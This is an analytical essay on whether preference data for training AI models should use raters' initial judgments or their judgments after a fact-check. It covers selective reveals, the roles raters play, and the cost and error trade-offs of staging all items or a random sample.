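*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes the preferences that people's behaviour reveals from what they would want if they were rational and informed. It sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI system does, and calls their satisfaction a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy. A quick vote for X resembles a revealed preference, and a vote after the fact-check is a step towards an informed one. For a staged protocol, the argument can be set out as follows:

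1. The rater values an answer for what it would do for the person who asked.
2. Her initial choice of X depends on a false belief, that its limit is safe.
3. The fact-check corrects this belief and affects her choice in no other way.
4. If someone would abandon a choice on learning a relevant fact, the choice she makes once she knows it is a better guide to what she wants.
5. The final judgment is therefore the truer preference, and the developer should train on it.

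The first premise is plausible for medical advice but not for a joke, where the reader's immediate enjoyment is most of the point. The second premise is an assumption about why the rater chose X. If she chose it for its warning about alcohol, the fact-check may not affect her reason.

The third premise is the weakest. Raters may switch because they want to please the researcher or because they trust a fact-checker too much, and self-anchoring may stop them from switching when they should. The fourth premise is hard to reject when the rater considers the fact relevant, but much less secure when only the designer does. Learning one fact does not make a rater fully informed, let alone rational, so the argument can show at most that the final judgment is closer to an informed preference than the initial one.

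Besides the simulations by Liang and colleagues, there is some practical support from human raters for training on better-informed judgments. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared different amounts of help for human raters who chose between model outputs. They started with a reward model that averaged 71.0 on a set of benchmarks, and added choices that the same raters had made under three conditions:

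| What raters had | Gain in the reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| Also a language model's notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, other AI tools and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 |

Raters judged different items in each condition, and the choice of items alone could account for a difference of up to 0.6 points, which makes the smallest gain doubtful but not the largest. The design also wasn't staged. Some of the benchmarks test for correct answers, which favours labels from raters who checked the facts.

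### Wrong, selective and missing reveals

The fact-check may itself be wrong. If fact-checkers err at random, they add noise, but if they are consistently too cautious about doses, the reward model learns to be too cautious as well. Initial judgments contain errors too, so the developer needs to know whether judgments made before or after the fact-check are more often right. The developer can measure this by including some items with known answers.

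A selective reveal is harder to detect because everything in it may be true. An extract from the leaflet that covers the daily limit favours Y, while one that covers alcohol might favour X, because only X mentions alcohol. Whoever chooses the extract, usually the developer, can therefore influence which answer wins.

The developer also influences initial judgments, by choosing the prompts, the raters and the wording of the question. But a fact-check aimed at one answer can steer a result much more precisely than a general instruction can. A better safeguard is to decide in advance which kinds of claim to check, and to check both answers for all of them. Staging also helps, because comparing the initial judgments with the later ones shows how far the reveal moved opinion.

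Users will read the model's answers without a fact-check, so the initial judgment is the right one for predicting what they will like at first sight. One objection, in the case of medical advice, is that users have to live with the consequences of an answer even if they never see the fact-check. They can't easily verify the advice themselves, which is a reason for someone to verify it during training.

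The reward model doesn't normally receive the fact-check either, and this is harder to answer. It has to infer from the text alone why Y won. It may learn that eight tablets is the correct limit, or that short, flat answers beat warm ones. The developer can reduce this risk by including pairs in which the warm answer gives the right limit and the flat one is wrong.

### What the raters are there to do

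Which judgment should count also depends on why the developer is asking people at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers don't have time to judge. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they can have authority, as representatives of the public whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. Coyne doesn't discuss staged protocols, but the roles point to different answers:

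| Role | Judgment favoured | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Final | The reveal contains what the designers know and care about |
| Evidence about facts | Final | The reveal is more reliable than the raters' unaided majority |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | Initial | The developer wants to know what people think now |
| Authority | Final | The developer doesn't control the reveal |

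Coyne's example of raters as an extension of designers is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreeing with them at least 75% of the time. In this role, a rater who prefers X has failed to answer as a designer who knows the limit would. The designers can overrule her, and a staged protocol is mostly useful for showing them where their raters lack information. If they want her reaction to an answer's style, her initial judgment may still match theirs better.

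Coyne's example of evidence about facts is whether a model is right about a medication dose. The final judgment is usually better for this kind of evidence, but a shared reveal makes raters' errors less independent. If 15 raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 95% of the time. If all 15 follow a fact-check that is right 90% of the time, their majority is also right 90% of the time, and adding more raters doesn't help. This favours initial judgments on subjects that raters know fairly well. It doesn't favour them for X and Y, because only 40% of raters prefer Y at first, and a majority of 15 such raters would choose Y only 21% of the time.

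When a developer uses raters to learn a community's preferences, the raters are like respondents in a poll. If the developer wants to know whether people find a phrase offensive, giving the raters an essay on its history makes them less like the public they represent. Their final judgments would instead indicate what the public would think if everyone had read the essay.

The authority role is the most difficult. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature", and people normally expect a legislature to hear the evidence before it votes, which favours the final judgment. But Coyne also argues that raters can't have independent authority while acting as an extension of the designers, and that training them on worked examples undermines their independence. Letting the developer choose what to reveal could also undermine it. Someone independent should therefore make that choice, or the raters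 should be able to ask for evidence themselves. Otherwise, the initial judgment is less informed but more clearly their own.

Coyne warns against describing the process in a way that appears to shift responsibility from designers to raters. A company would do this if it showed the public only the evidence against X and then announced that the public had chosen Y.

A developer can give raters different roles for different qualities of an answer. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and designing a procedure for each. For X and Y, the developer could take ratings of tone from the first stage and ratings of accuracy from the second. X would then get credit for its warmth but not for the dose it gives. Coyne acknowledges that somebody still has to decide how much tone should count against accuracy.

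### What 1,000 minutes buy

Final judgments cost more. Suppose that a single judgment takes two minutes and a staged one takes five, because the rater has to read the reveal and look at both answers again. A budget of 1,000 minutes then buys 500 single items or 200 staged ones. (If showing the leaflet from the start takes three minutes, it also buys 333 advice-first judgments, which are a cheaper source of informed labels.)

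The smaller set is worth more when initial judgments are wrong in a consistent direction. Suppose the developer wants to know how often informed raters prefer a new model's answers to an old one's, and the true figure is about 50%. The 500 single judgments have a margin of error of 4.4 points and the 200 staged ones have 6.9. But the single judgments estimate what uninformed raters prefer. If b is the difference between the two groups' preferences, as a proportion, the expected squared errors are equal when

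0.25 / 500 + b² = 0.25 / 200

which gives a b of about 0.027. If the fact-check shifts opinion by more than about three points, the 200 staged items give the better estimate, assuming that the final judgments are what the developer wants to measure.

For training, random errors matter too. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) studies a method related to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It derives a bound on the training error that is proportional to

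1 / ((1 − 2ε) × √n)

where n is the number of labels and ε is the share that have been reversed at random. If 10% of final judgments are wrong, 200 of them give (1 − 0.2) × √200 = 11.3. If 25% of initial judgments are wrong, 500 of them give (1 − 0.5) × √500 = 11.2. With final judgments that are 90% accurate, the larger set is therefore better only if initial judgments are more than about 75% accurate. This is a comparison of bounds, so the threshold is rough.

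The calculation doesn't apply to X and Y, because the errors in their initial judgments aren't random. Random reversals of fewer than half the labels can't change which answer a reward model ranks higher, and *ROPO* (2024) derives the same result for DPO. In the example, 25% of informed raters prefer X and 41% of the judgments changed. If the initial judgments were randomly reversed versions of the final ones, X would have 0.25 × 0.59 + 0.75 × 0.41 = 45.5% of the initial vote, but it has 60%. More initial judgments would therefore only make the reward model rank X above Y more reliably.

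In their work on the Skywork reward models, Liu and colleagues also found that training on an extra 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on their starting model.

A developer can also buy some of each kind of label. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained language models on questions with known answers, using correct labels and labels that cost a tenth as much, from a small, less accurate model. Cheap labels alone worked best on a very small budget, and correct labels alone worked best on a large one. On budgets in between, training on many cheap labels first and then on fewer correct ones worked best. A developer could do the same with initial and final judgments, although human first impressions may mislead a model more consistently than those cheap labels did.

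### Staging a random subset

Another compromise is to collect an initial judgment on every item and reveal the facts on only a random sample. With the times above, raters can cover 350 items in 1,000 minutes, 100 of them staged. Suppose raters initially prefer the new model's answer on 58% of the 350 items, and on the 100 staged items ten raters switch away from the new model and two switch to it. The net loss is eight points, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 8 = 50%.

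Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how large such a sample should be. They have in mind a cheap rating, such as an AI judge's, alongside an expensive one, such as a person's, but the formula also fits the two stages of a protocol. The best share of items to stage is

√( (c₁ / c₂) × M / (V − M) )

where c₁ is the cost of the initial judgment and c₂ is the extra cost of the second stage. M is the share of raters who switch, and V is s × (1 − s), where s is the share who finally prefer the new model. If the formula gives more than 1, or if M is at least as large as V, the developer should stage everything.

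Here the two stages take two and three minutes, M is 0.12 and V is 0.25, so the best share of items to stage is 78%. Staging that share is barely more precise than staging all 200 items that the budget allows. The plan with 350 items is less precise, with a margin of error of 7.8 points, compared with 6.9 for staging all 200. For X and Y, where 41% of raters switch, the developer should stage every item.

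Sampling saves more when the reveal is expensive. If a pharmacist needs 30 minutes to check each pair, the best share falls to 25%, and the squared error is 28% lower than if the developer staged everything on the same budget.

The developer can also stage some kinds of item more often than others. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, up to a limit, the sampling rate should be proportional to the square root of the cheap rating's expected squared error. If 36% of raters change their rating of medical answers and 4% change their rating of poems, the developer should stage medical answers three times as often, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Raters shouldn't know in advance which items will have a second stage, because they might read those more carefully.

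This correction adjusts the average but not the individual labels. In the example with 350 items, 250 still have only an initial judgment, and a reward model trained on those judgments would learn any mistakes they contain. If the sample shows large shifts on medical answers and almost none on poems, the developer can keep the single judgments for poems and pay for staged ones for medical answers.
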